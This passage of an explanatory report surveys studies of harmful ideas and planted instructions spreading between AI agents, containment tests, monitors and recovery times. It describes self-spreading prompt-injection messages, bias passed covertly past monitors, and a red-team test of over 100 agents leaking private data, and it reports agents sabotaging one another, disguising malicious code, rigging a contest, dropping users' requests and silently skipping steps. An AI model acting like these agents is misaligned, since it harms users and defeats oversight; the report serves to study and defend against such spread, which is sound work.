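For the action messages, the chance of success at each meeting fell slightly after the first step and then held steady. It depended heavily on where an agent had saved the message. Agents that had written it into their standing instructions, which they saw at the start of every session, affected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in some other file. The first group made 88% of the attempts, so the overall rate was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea tends to spread when each affected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of success per meeting. This is the same condition as R above 1, and with p at 50%, each affected agent needs to meet only slightly more than two others.

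These results also show why experiments should measure onward transmission separately. When the message was in some other file, 68% of meetings failed because the affected agent didn't pass it on, and only 14% because the other agent didn't take it up. The Tencent experiment measured only whether the receiving agent acted. That measure would greatly overstate R in a system where most affected agents don't pass the message on.

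Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", mainly because the spread was easy to disrupt. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for messages that could get past it. Warned agents often persuaded affected ones to remove the idea. Giving agents a task also reduced spread, mostly because it distracted affected agents from mentioning the idea. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

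The messages mostly failed on a local copy of Moltbook, where the agents diluted them when reposting. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts to spread messages this way but no evidence that any had been very successful.

The harmful content often faded too, as agents retelling an idea in their own words tended to shift it towards something they found more acceptable. One message about the rights of AI systems became little more than advice to treat other minds with respect, and it kept spreading just as well. Counting transmissions alone would overstate the harm in a case like this.

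### How far the reassurance goes

Anderson thinks these results show that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that they may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in real groups of agents. He also thinks it is still unclear how strong the spread was in the July attack.

That caution seems right, because the July agents had a motive that the laboratory agents lacked. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to spread ideas unrelated to the agents' work, so the work hindered the spread. On the July message board, agents could find help with the tasks they were stuck on. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not make an agent suspicious of a colleague's useful shortcut, but no one has tested this.

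Even near-total immunity may not stop a fault from spreading when agents have many contacts. Suppose a warning worked in all 100 independent meetings in a test. By the 3/n rule, the chance of adoption could still be as high as 3%. R would then be at most 0.3 for an agent that meets ten others, but could be as high as 1.5 for one that posts to a board with 50 readers. Showing that the warning keeps R below 1 on that board would take more than 150 meetings without a failure, and more still if the meetings resembled one another.

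More capable models were not always safer. In the chain set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tuned their messages to Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so messages tuned to the other models may work better on them than these did.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports stronger spread in a different setting. Its simulated agents were personal assistants that never contacted one another, but their users exchanged ordinary documents and asked the assistants to read and write them. A planted instruction could enter one assistant's memory, reappear in a later document and reach the next assistant. In the larger simulations, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60 to 80% of the agents, through chains of up to eight steps. In a large population that mixes at random, an outbreak of that size would correspond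 to an R of roughly 1.5 to 2, but this is only a rough guide because the simulated workplaces are small and structured.

This was a deliberate attack. The researchers tuned it for each model, and a service the attacker controlled restored the instruction at every step. Without that service, the instruction degraded as assistants summarised and reworded it. Strict limits on outside connections would block the service. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of danger from attackers than from faults that spread by accident.

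### Biases that leave no visible message

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler form of transmission, in which one agent's bias reaches others through messages that never mention it. A warning or filter may therefore have nothing to recognise. This transmission relies on odd associations inside a model. In one case, a model told to favour a certain number also became much more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, although the instructions never mentioned lions.

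The researchers gave such an instruction to the first of six agents in a chain, and each agent then wrote a message to the next. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent named the animal. Because talking about any number changed the agents' answers, the researchers compared the chosen numbers with random ones. On average, the chosen numbers made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion as the random numbers did. By the sixth agent, the ratio had fallen to about two. The difference was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for three of the ten animals tested.

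The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. The researchers tested a chain of three agents on questions about common misconceptions, comparing numbers that made the first agent more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, it would be below 0.1 points by about the seventh agent.

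Weckbecker and colleagues tested two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used the same model for every agent in a chain. The associations differ from model to model, so mixing models in a group would probably interrupt the spread. The first agent also had explicit instructions to share its love of the number. The listing of *Thought Virus* at the machine-learning conference ICML replaces "viral misalignment" in the subtitle with the milder "spreading subliminal biases", which describes the results better.

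Anderson points out that this kind of transmission would be much harder to filter or monitor than an open message. That matters if someone finds a version with a large effect. So far it has been hard to detect but weak, and it fades at every step.

### Comparing the set-ups

| Study | What passed between agents | How the next agent met it | Steps tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Unsafe work in progress | It took over the task | 1 | Harm in 40–95% of runs |
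| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | A harmless or harmful idea | Messages from a teammate | 1 or 2 | AI supremacy spread in three of six models |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | An idea or a request for an action | A short conversation | Up to 10 | About 50% per meeting for actions; almost none after a warning |
| Weckbecker and colleagues | A hidden bias | An ordinary message | Up to 5 | The bias weakened at each step |
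| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | A planted instruction | A shared document | Up to 8 | 60–80% of agents reached |

The high figures from Tencent and the low ones from Papadopoulos and colleagues are compatible because the unsafe plan reached the agent differently in each test. In the Tencent test, it arrived as the history of the agent's own task, with the next action already prepared. In the Papadopoulos test, it came from a separate agent that the recipient could question, ignore or try to correct. Agents seem far more wary of what another agent tells them than of what appears to be their own unfinished work. If that holds generally, handovers and shared task records deserve at least as much attention as messages between agents.

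The researchers planted the initial fault in all of these experiments, so none of them shows how often naturally arising faults are the kind that spread.

### What a group of agents would have to log

To estimate R, someone would have to run a group of agents and link each harmful action to what the agent had read before it. Wu and colleagues suggest varying the connections between agents, the place where the first fault starts and the recipients' defences. The log would need to cover:

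- every occasion on which a harmful plan reached a clean agent, including those on which the agent ignored it
- what the agent did next, with harm, refusal, safe completion and stalling as separate outcomes
- whether it passed the plan on, and which agents then read it
- when each affected agent stopped, and whether it corrected itself, reached the end of its run or had someone stop it
- each agent's model, instructions and other reading, to help separate agents that caught the fault from those that arrived at it independently

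Suppose such a log contains 200 affected agents that made 1,000 contacts, 150 of which led to adoption. Each agent made five contacts on average, and 15% of contacts led to adoption, so R is 0.75 and the expected cascade is four agents. Now suppose a comparison group that never saw the plan shows that 50 of the 150 would have done the same thing anyway. R falls to 0.5 and the expected cascade to two agents. The log also has to run until the affected agents have stopped, or it will miss later contacts and R will look too low.

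An average such as R can also hide large differences between agents. If five of the 200 agents in the example had caused 100 of the 150 adoptions, the other 195 would have affected an average of about 0.26 agents each. Isolating those five early would have prevented most of the harm, but another group might have no such agents or twenty of them. So 200 affected agents from 20 separate first faults would be much better evidence about R than 200 from a single cascade.

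## Containment tests in large populations of agents

A containment test measures how well a safeguard, such as isolating the agents that spread a fault most, limits the fault's spread. Researchers introduce a fault into a group of interacting agents, apply the safeguard in only some runs, and compare how many agents are affected with and without it. They also have to measure how much useful work the safeguard prevents, because switching off every agent would contain any fault but leave no work done.

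The test needs runs without a fault too. Suppose the fault is a false report of a drug shortage, and the safeguard is a rule that hospitals' purchasing agents must confirm a shortage with the wholesaler before buying extra. Without the rule, 300 of 1,000 agents buy extra after the report, compared with 20 on an ordinary day. With the rule, 60 do so after the report and 20 on an ordinary day. The report therefore causes 280 extra purchases without the rule and 40 with it, so the rule prevents about 86% of them. If it also delays 5% of orders in real shortages, the hospitals can weigh that cost against the benefit. (These numbers are invented.)

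### A market crash with 400 agents

The market simulation that Wang and Saxena published in September 2026 comes close to this design. They first gave each of three AI models 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and had it choose whether to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the stock, the recent change in its price, whether the agent's 300 shares had lost money, and whether a headline reported an investigation into the company. They then turned each model's 324 answers into probabilities that determined how the simulated agents traded, so the simulation mostly used a table of recorded choices rather than hundreds of running models.

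The market had one stock worth $100 and some ordinary traders who bought below that price and sold above it. Without any agents, a sell-off similar in size to the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2%. The average fall was 17.3% with 400 agents that traded the way DeepSeek V4 Flash had. These agents tended to sell when the falling price put them at a loss, which lowered the price further and led others to sell.

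The 17.3% fall occurred with only one of the three models, DeepSeek. With 400 agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the fall was 10.8%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which never traded on price changes alone, it stayed at 9.2%. The DeepSeek test also began with no market safeguards, and the researchers then added them one at a time.

| Conditions | Fall after a fake headline | Fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
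| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| With the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| With a rule that a second source must confirm a headline | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| With limits that stop an agent trading after a set loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| With a freeze on agents' new orders after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The freeze worked better because it responded to a sharp fall within one minute and did not wait for an AI model's decision.

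A drawback of the freeze was that the agents' own trades sometimes set it off. In an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

A safeguard that looked reasonable, automatically selling each agent's shares after a 3% loss, made price drops much worse. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks because each round of forced sales pushed more agents past the 3% limit.

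The result depends on the timing of the agents' decisions and the depth of the market. Every agent made a decision once every four minutes. When the researchers gave each agent its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the share of fake-headline runs in which the price fell at least 5% dropped from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents on these varied intervals, the share was 97%. The simulated stock was also thinly traded, and it took 1,500 agents to reliably crash a market five times deeper. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1% of the agent trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 accounts would all have to trade the same stock on the same model's decisions.

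### Self-repair with the answer supplied

A system that repairs its own faults would need fewer outside limits. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested for this ability using chains of calculations in which each step uses the result of the one before. They introduced a fault into one step and checked whether the final answer was still right. When a tool failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculation itself and recovered every time. It never recovered from three subtler faults, such as corrupted information from an earlier step, and trying again only repeated the mistake.

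The researchers then added a router, an AI model that decides how to handle each step. In chains of seven steps, the average number of later steps that a fault corrupted dropped from 4.6 to 0.8. However, the researchers had given the router the correct result from before the fault, so the drop doesn't show that the system can contain faults on its own. In a follow-up test with subtler faults, the system recovered in 16 of 24 cases when the router had the correct result. Without it, the system recovered in only two of 24, no better than with simpler routers.

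Most of the apparent self-containment therefore came from information that the test supplied. In real use, agents would need another source of trusted earlier results, such as a database they can't alter. That could be a very good safeguard, but then the database itself would need testing. The experiment doesn't show that agents can never notice such faults for themselves. It was small, used only Claude models, and had a single agent carry out every step, so no agent had the chance to catch another's mistake.

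Researchers should apply the same check to other successful containment tests. The warning that stopped most mind viruses is a fair safeguard to test because an operator could give it in real use, but it also identified the kind of fault the agents should expect.

A monitor might detect the spread without identifying what is spreading. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each agent's activity predicts what the others do next, through messages, shared memory, tools and how they carry out tasks. Their detector raises an alarm when this influence grows and spreads in a self-reinforcing way. It needs no examples of earlier attacks, and they report that it finds cascades sooner and more accurately than monitors that read the messages. But an alarm helps contain a fault only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI let its test continue after the June alert about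 the agents' message board. A containment test should therefore run until something stops the fault, and count the agents affected between the alarm and the response.

### Microsoft's platform with over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a population much closer to real use. Over 100 agents ran on an internal platform, each acting for a person. They used several OpenAI models and had different instructions and memories. Before the tests, they had spent weeks posting on a forum, exchanging messages and trading. The platform's basic safeguards included a 30-minute wait between posts, limits on tool use and a voting system that restricted unpopular agents.

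In one test, a single malicious message reached all six agents in the group. Each disclosed private data and passed the message on. The agents' action limits stopped the message after more than 12 minutes, too late to prevent any of the disclosures. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented supporting evidence. One agent wrote 108 of the comments, so counting comments would overstate how many agents joined in.

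*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft post, says that the message in the first test passed through more than 100 agents. The original account reports six agents and more than 100 calls to AI models, and is probably right because it describes the test in detail. Each agent was asked to forward the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1. The test shows that a message can keep passing from agent to agent, but not that it can multiply through a large population.

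A few agents began to warn others about suspicious content without being told to. One wrote a popular post about privacy, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked. This resistance is encouraging, but Microsoft does not report how often it occurred, so it is unclear how much protection it provided.

The spread of resistance also makes the tests harder to interpret. Agents that faced a later attack may have read about an earlier one. If the researchers had added a new safeguard halfway through, they could have credited it with caution that the agents had already learned from each other. To separate the two effects, researchers would need several populations, some with the safeguard and some without. Microsoft Research calls for controlled tests to measure the risks and how well safeguards work.

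### Groups that stay tipped

Removing the source of a fault may not be enough if the agents keep reinforcing it among themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this in groups of 50 copies of one model. Each agent supported one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose. Agents had no memory of earlier choices. For nearly all the models and opinions, one formula gave the probability that an agent chose the first opinion:

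P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is how strongly the majority influences each agent, and h is the model's own bias toward one opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time. If everyone else supports the other opinion, it chooses its preferred one only 4% of the time. A large group that someone has pushed to the other side will stay there, with about 94% of agents supporting the opinion they lean against. If h is 0.3 instead, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its preferred opinion 77% of the time, and a large group pushed to the other side returns by itself. Testing the agents one at a time would show only a modest difference between these two groups.

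The researchers found that a group sometimes keeps an opinion after the agents pushing it leave, and sometimes doesn't. In one case they added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after they left. On another topic, even 225 such agents shifted the group only while they were present. The researchers estimated that a group could get stuck on more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions with Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. In some cases, adding fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten others was enough to tip the group. A containment test that stops as soon as it has isolated the source would miss effects that persist afterward.

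In this study, "misalignment" means only that a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose if opinions started evenly split. Some of the choices are trivial, such as tea or coffee. The agents only had to name an opinion, so the results are good evidence of conformity but much weaker evidence about harmful actions.

Groups of agents that do remember can also switch from one convention to another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a game in random pairs. The two agents in a pair each chose a name and scored points if the names matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and the whole group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added agents that always used another name, and the whole group switched to it once the number of added agents passed a threshold. Similar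 experiments with people found a threshold of about 25% of the group.

The share of committed AI agents needed to change a group's convention depends heavily on which convention is replacing which. A follow-up paper, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), used a mathematical model of large populations based on how real language models choose. With one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could move the group from one word to another, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. Going through a third word sometimes made a switch easier, though fewer than 10% of such routes reduced the total number of committed agents needed. There is therefore no single share of compromised agents that a population can tolerate, because a group that resists one harmful convention may quickly adopt another.

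Critics object that the original result reflects what the models learned in training rather than anything that emerged in the group. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that groups favoured certain names even when individual agents had no initial preference. That is a reasonable answer about where the preference came from, but it doesn't show that thresholds from a naming game apply to agents doing real work.

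### What a simulation can establish

Researchers can simulate a very large population if the agents do very little. An early example, *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), simulated up to a million agents that could read images and found that one tampered image could spread through conversations between random pairs. Later studies use smaller groups with more varied behaviour, or measure some agents' choices and calculate from them what a larger population would do.

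| Study | Number of agents | Models in one group | How agents affect each other | Compared with and without a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Mostly up to 800 | Usually one | Through a market price | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One agent, several steps | One | Each step uses the last result | Yes |
| Microsoft Research | Over 100, but six in the forwarding test | Several, all from OpenAI | Posts and messages | No |
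| De Marzo and colleagues | Usually 50 | One | Each sees everyone's opinion | No |
| Ashery and colleagues | Usually 24 | One | Random pairs | No |

Extrapolating from small groups of agents to large ones can give wrong results. An earlier study by De Marzo and two colleagues, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), found that for most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakens in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to how well agents read a long list of opinions, since they still recognise a strong majority but miss a slight one. If that is right, a website that displayed the totals might restore the tendency, and the group's behaviour would depend on a detail of the page design.

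The other simplifications don't all bias the results in the same direction. Using copies of one model probably exaggerates the danger. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models, the 2010-sized crash reached 12.8% rather than 17.3%. Mixing them did not prevent the fake-headline crash, because all three models usually sold when they saw the headline. A fixed network leaves out the new channels that agents sometimes find, as they did in July, but a network in which every agent sees every other has far more contact than most real ones. The tests also leave out human operators, who might stop a fault but might also approve a bad plan.

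Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, think simulation may be the best way to study how a group of agents behaves before deployment, but they are much more cautious about using it to predict what will happen after it. Short runs, simple tasks and a limited choice of actions can all hide failures. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because a simulation can look realistic in general without matching any particular organisation. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "still unreliable", citing their inconsistent and biased behaviour.

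Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. This is sensible for small errors but can greatly underestimate the failure rate near a tipping point. In the market simulation, the fake headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% with 200. Someone who had tested 100 agents and applied a safety factor of ten would have expected 20%. If the simulation produced no failures, the method gives an estimate of zero regardless of the safety factor.

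Comparisons between safeguards seem more trustworthy than the failure rates. Wang and Saxena varied their market in 15 ways, including the number of ordinary traders and how often agents made decisions. The size of the crashes changed a great deal, but the freeze and the loss limits together always kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it would have been without agents. That result is useful to an engineer even without an estimate of how likely a crash is.

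### The missing study

None of these experiments combines a large mixed population, realistic tasks, ordinary safeguards and faults that researchers didn't choose for their ability to spread. The choice of faults may matter most, because faults chosen to spread are weak evidence of how far ordinary ones would. Researchers could instead draw faults at random from the logs of real systems and release each one without knowing whether it would spread. These faults might include a wrong price, an outdated instruction or a misleading shortcut.

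The population would need agents from several developers, roughly in proportion to how much people use them. The agents would have memory, the usual tools and work copied from real organisations, and could form new connections. The usual human staff would be on duty and still have their other work to do. Reid and colleagues warn that people often supervise pilot projects more closely than normal operations, which can hide problems until supervision is relaxed.

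Each fault would have to be tested in a fresh or fully reset population, with the safeguard switched on at random. Five hundred agents that share a message board count as a single trial because they can affect one another. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of faults escape would take about 300 trials with the safeguard on and no escapes. Repeating some of these trials with the safeguard off would show whether it was what contained the faults, and runs with no fault would show how much it reduces the agents' normal work.

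Researchers should also repeat the test at several population sizes. Suppose a typical fault affects five agents in a population of 100. If it still affects about five in a population of 1,000, something is containing it locally. If it affects 50, the damage is growing with the population, and a larger deployment could be much worse. The number of contacts per agent should change with population size as it does in real use, because keeping it fixed could hide the growth that the test is meant to detect.

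Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests, then small pilots, then monitored deployment, and investigating whenever the results of one stage differ from those of the last. In the later stages, a company could use harmless markers instead of real faults, for example by putting an invented product code in a shared file and counting how many agents copy it. This would measure contact and copying under real conditions, but agents might treat a meaningless code very differently from a harmful shortcut that helps them finish their work.

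## How long recovery takes

Recovery time has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the failure until someone recognises it. Containment then lasts until the fault stops reaching more agents, and restoration lasts from that point until the system works normally again. Restoration is separate from containment because a fault that has stopped spreading can leave behind wrong orders, altered files and agents that still act on it.

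Suppose one hospital's agent wrongly records that two drugs are interchangeable, and other hospitals' purchasing agents copy the entry from a shared file. A pharmacist notices after 30 hours, staff lock the file two hours later, and correcting the orders takes another four days. Recovery takes 128 hours in total, but a company could truthfully report two hours if it measured only the time from the alert to stopping the spread.

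The parts of a recovery can also come in a different order. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped on 12 July for unknown reasons, a week before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. Recording the date of each event is safer than assuming that containment follows detection.

Recovery time also depends on who does the repair. An agent that notices its own mistake can fix it in seconds. People are slower, partly because they first have to work out what happened, but they can do things that agents often can't or shouldn't, such as cancelling a contract or deciding which of two users should get their way.

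### The race between spread and response

If a fault starts with N₀ affected agents and the number doubles every d hours, then after T hours the number is

N₀ × 2^(T/d)

Here T includes the time for both detection and containment. If the number of affected agents doubles every 2 hours and the response takes 12 hours, the number doubles six times and grows 64-fold. A 10-hour response would halve the final number, and a 6-hour response would limit the growth to eight-fold.

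The doubling time depends on R and on how long each round of spread takes. If each affected agent affects 1.5 others within an hour and then stops, the number of affected agents doubles about every 1.7 hours. If each round takes a minute, the number doubles about every 1.7 minutes, and people have almost no chance of keeping up. When R is below 1, the number shrinks without any response, so a slow response does much less harm.

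The formula assumes that nearly every agent an affected agent meets is still unaffected, which becomes less true as more agents are affected. Suppose 1,000 agents mix at random, the number affected doubles every 2 hours at first, and the response comes after 12 hours. Starting from one affected agent, the formula gives 64 affected agents by then, and the usual S-shaped growth curve gives about 60. Starting from ten, the formula gives 640 and the curve about 390. Starting from 100, the formula gives 6,400, more than the whole population, while the curve gives about 880. The formula is a reasonable guide while fewer than about a tenth of the agents are affected.

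Once most agents have the fault, a faster response protects few others, but it still shortens the time that affected agents spend doing harm. That time can matter more than the number of agents affected. In the 12 hours the fault takes to spread from one agent to 64, the affected agents work for about 180 agent-hours. If staff then stop the spread but need another 12 hours to reset the 64 agents, which keep working in the meantime, that adds 768 agent-hours.

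### Errors that agents correct themselves

A single agent often corrects its own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,202 errors by agents doing tasks on a desktop computer and found that they recovered from 659, or 54.8%, by the end of the record. The agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it. The time from recognition to recovery varied more, and the median recovery took two steps.

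That median covers only the errors from which agents recovered. If the other 45% count as taking longer than any observed recovery, the median for all 1,202 errors is about the 91st percentile of the observed recovery times, which is probably much more than two steps.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more extreme example of the same problem. It estimates that an agent that reasons its way around a broken tool takes 1 to 2.5 seconds per failure. But when several tools failed in combinations nobody had planned for, some agents carried on to the end of the task and silently skipped steps. The recovery time in those cases was "effectively infinite" because the agents never started to recover. An average over only the successful recoveries would leave out these cases and still be a few seconds.

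Groups can have trouble recovering even when someone points out the error. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of 3,211 failed runs, the agents kept to a wrong framing of the problem after a correction in 62% of cases. This suggests that supplying the right answer is often not enough, but 62% is not the chance that a group fails to recover, because the sample leaves out every group that accepted a correction and succeeded.

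### A song chart for 168,480 agents

The best evidence on whether large populations correct themselves comes from an experiment on song recommendations. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people listened to songs by unknown bands and chose which to download. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and an early lead that was partly luck could turn a song into a hit.

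Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 AI models on 48 new songs, which they generated with AI and presented as titles and lyrics without sound. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each model, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds":

- one independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices
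- eight weak-influence worlds, in which 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song already had, with the titles in random order
- eight strong-influence worlds, in which 720 agents each saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents acted one after another, and each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. Every influence world started with every count at zero, so different songs could take an early lead by chance.

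Seeing the counts changed what all 13 models recommended. By the researchers' measure, a world's recommendations differed from the independent ones by an average of about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

To measure self-correction, they asked whether later choices in a world were closer to independent judgement than earlier ones:

1. They ranked the songs by their recommendations in the independent world, which shows what the model's agents prefer when they can't see each other's choices.
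2. They split the recommendations in each influence world into an earlier and a later half.
3. For each half separately, they calculated the rank correlation with the independent world. A value of 1 means the same order of songs, and 0 means no relation.
4. They subtracted the first correlation from the second. A positive result means that the later agents moved back towards independent judgement.

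In the original Music Lab data, the human groups moved back towards independent judgement in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the AI models, some worlds moved towards independent judgement and others moved away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

A change of zero can mean that a population went wrong and never recovered, or that it had little to correct. Both cases seem to occur in the data. In GPT-5's strong-influence worlds, the songs' shares of recommendations correlated at 0.82 with their shares in the independent world. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the correlation was only 0.12, and the choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the rest almost perfectly (0.998). Unlike GPT-5's populations, Gemma's stayed with whatever the first agents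 happened to choose, so the average over all 13 models makes the capable ones look worse than they are.

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and how far it departed from independent judgement was −0.85. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which is borderline statistically significant. GPT-5 departed about as far as people did under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far. None of the 13 models is among the strongest now, so today's agents may well herd less on a task this simple. But less herding did not ensure self-correction, and Hashemi and colleagues think harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could make herding worse again.

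Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average departure under strong influence by more than a third. Engineers could try the same approach in other systems, making agents examine more options before they see what is popular, or at least before they choose.

The comparison with people is rough. The people heard music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation. Each population of agents ran on a single model, and its agents could not talk to each other, had no incentive to be accurate or to conform, and made their choices only once. Self-correction here means that newcomers chose differently, a much weaker form of correction than a working agent noticing and undoing its own mistake. The worlds ended after 720 agents,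 so a correction could still have come later. The experiment measured progress in choices, not hours, so it can't give a recovery time to compare with how fast a fault spreads.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

In August 2026, Anthropic tested a different kind of recovery, in which agents first had to stop fighting. A program ran on a shared machine, and three copies of one model each had to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours.

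The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised malicious code as someone else's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: truce, in which all the agents agreed on a way out; force, in which one locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; and no settlement within the four hours.

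With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Conflicts among newer models were also shorter, and most ended within two hours. This is encouraging evidence that agents can end conflicts they have started, although it comes from copies of one developer's models in a single type of dispute. A truce also doesn't mean that a run was peaceful, because some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in.

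A conflict can also end without restoring what users asked for. Three users had each asked for the program to be switched to a different programming language, and only one switch was possible. In many of the successful runs, the agents handled this well by stopping, removing the damage and asking a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Judged only by recovery time, these runs went well, even though the agents had negotiated away two of the three users' requests.

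A fuller test would record when the sabotage stopped, when the last malicious script was gone and when the program worked again. These times could be hours apart. For each user, the test would also record whether the agent had finished the job or handed the decision back.

### Why the 2010 flash crash ended quickly

Automated systems react to one another in financial markets, where recovery times are well known. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares had already fallen 3.9% when it lost another 5.5% in five minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the US market regulator.

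At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds in the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. According to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, the broad indexes recovered almost all of their sudden losses within 90 seconds, and individual shares took about 20 minutes. Investors' confidence took far longer to recover, and by the end of August they had withdrawn nearly $57 billion from US share funds.

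According to the regulators' findings, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the pause gave traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. It could do this in five seconds because it did not require a human decision. Two other conditions probably helped. The companies were still worth about as much as they had been that morning, so buyers outside the cascade had a reason to step in. Exchanges also had exact records of every trade and the authority to cancel the most absurd ones, and they cancelled more than 20,000.

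A pause alone may do little where those conditions are missing. If purchasing agents have all copied a false entry about a drug, they will resume with the same entry after a five-second pause. The pause also has to be triggered. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the exchange pause never started after the fake headline.

### Published times for agent incidents

No published account of an incident among interacting agents gives all three parts of the recovery time. Several give the detection time, which was days or weeks.

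| Incident | Start | First noticed | Spread stopped | Normal work restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board | 12 May | Late May, by one team | 6 July | Tests resumed on 7 July, with a new board by the next day |
| The July board and attack, at OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | Between 20 and 29 July | No date published |
| The same attack, at Hugging Face | 9 July | No exact time published | 13 July | No date published |
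| Agents on the German wiki | Late May | By 21 June, apparently | 22 June | No date published |

The detection time for the first board depends on who has to notice. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, about two weeks after the first note. The company did not open a security incident until 5 July, 54 days after the first note. Staff then promptly repaired the software store and resumed testing, which would have looked like a fast recovery if nobody had checked for a relapse.

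In the attack on Hugging Face, people at both Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating before anyone connected the two investigations. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's own alert came 11 days after the second board began, and its staff found the link a day later, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

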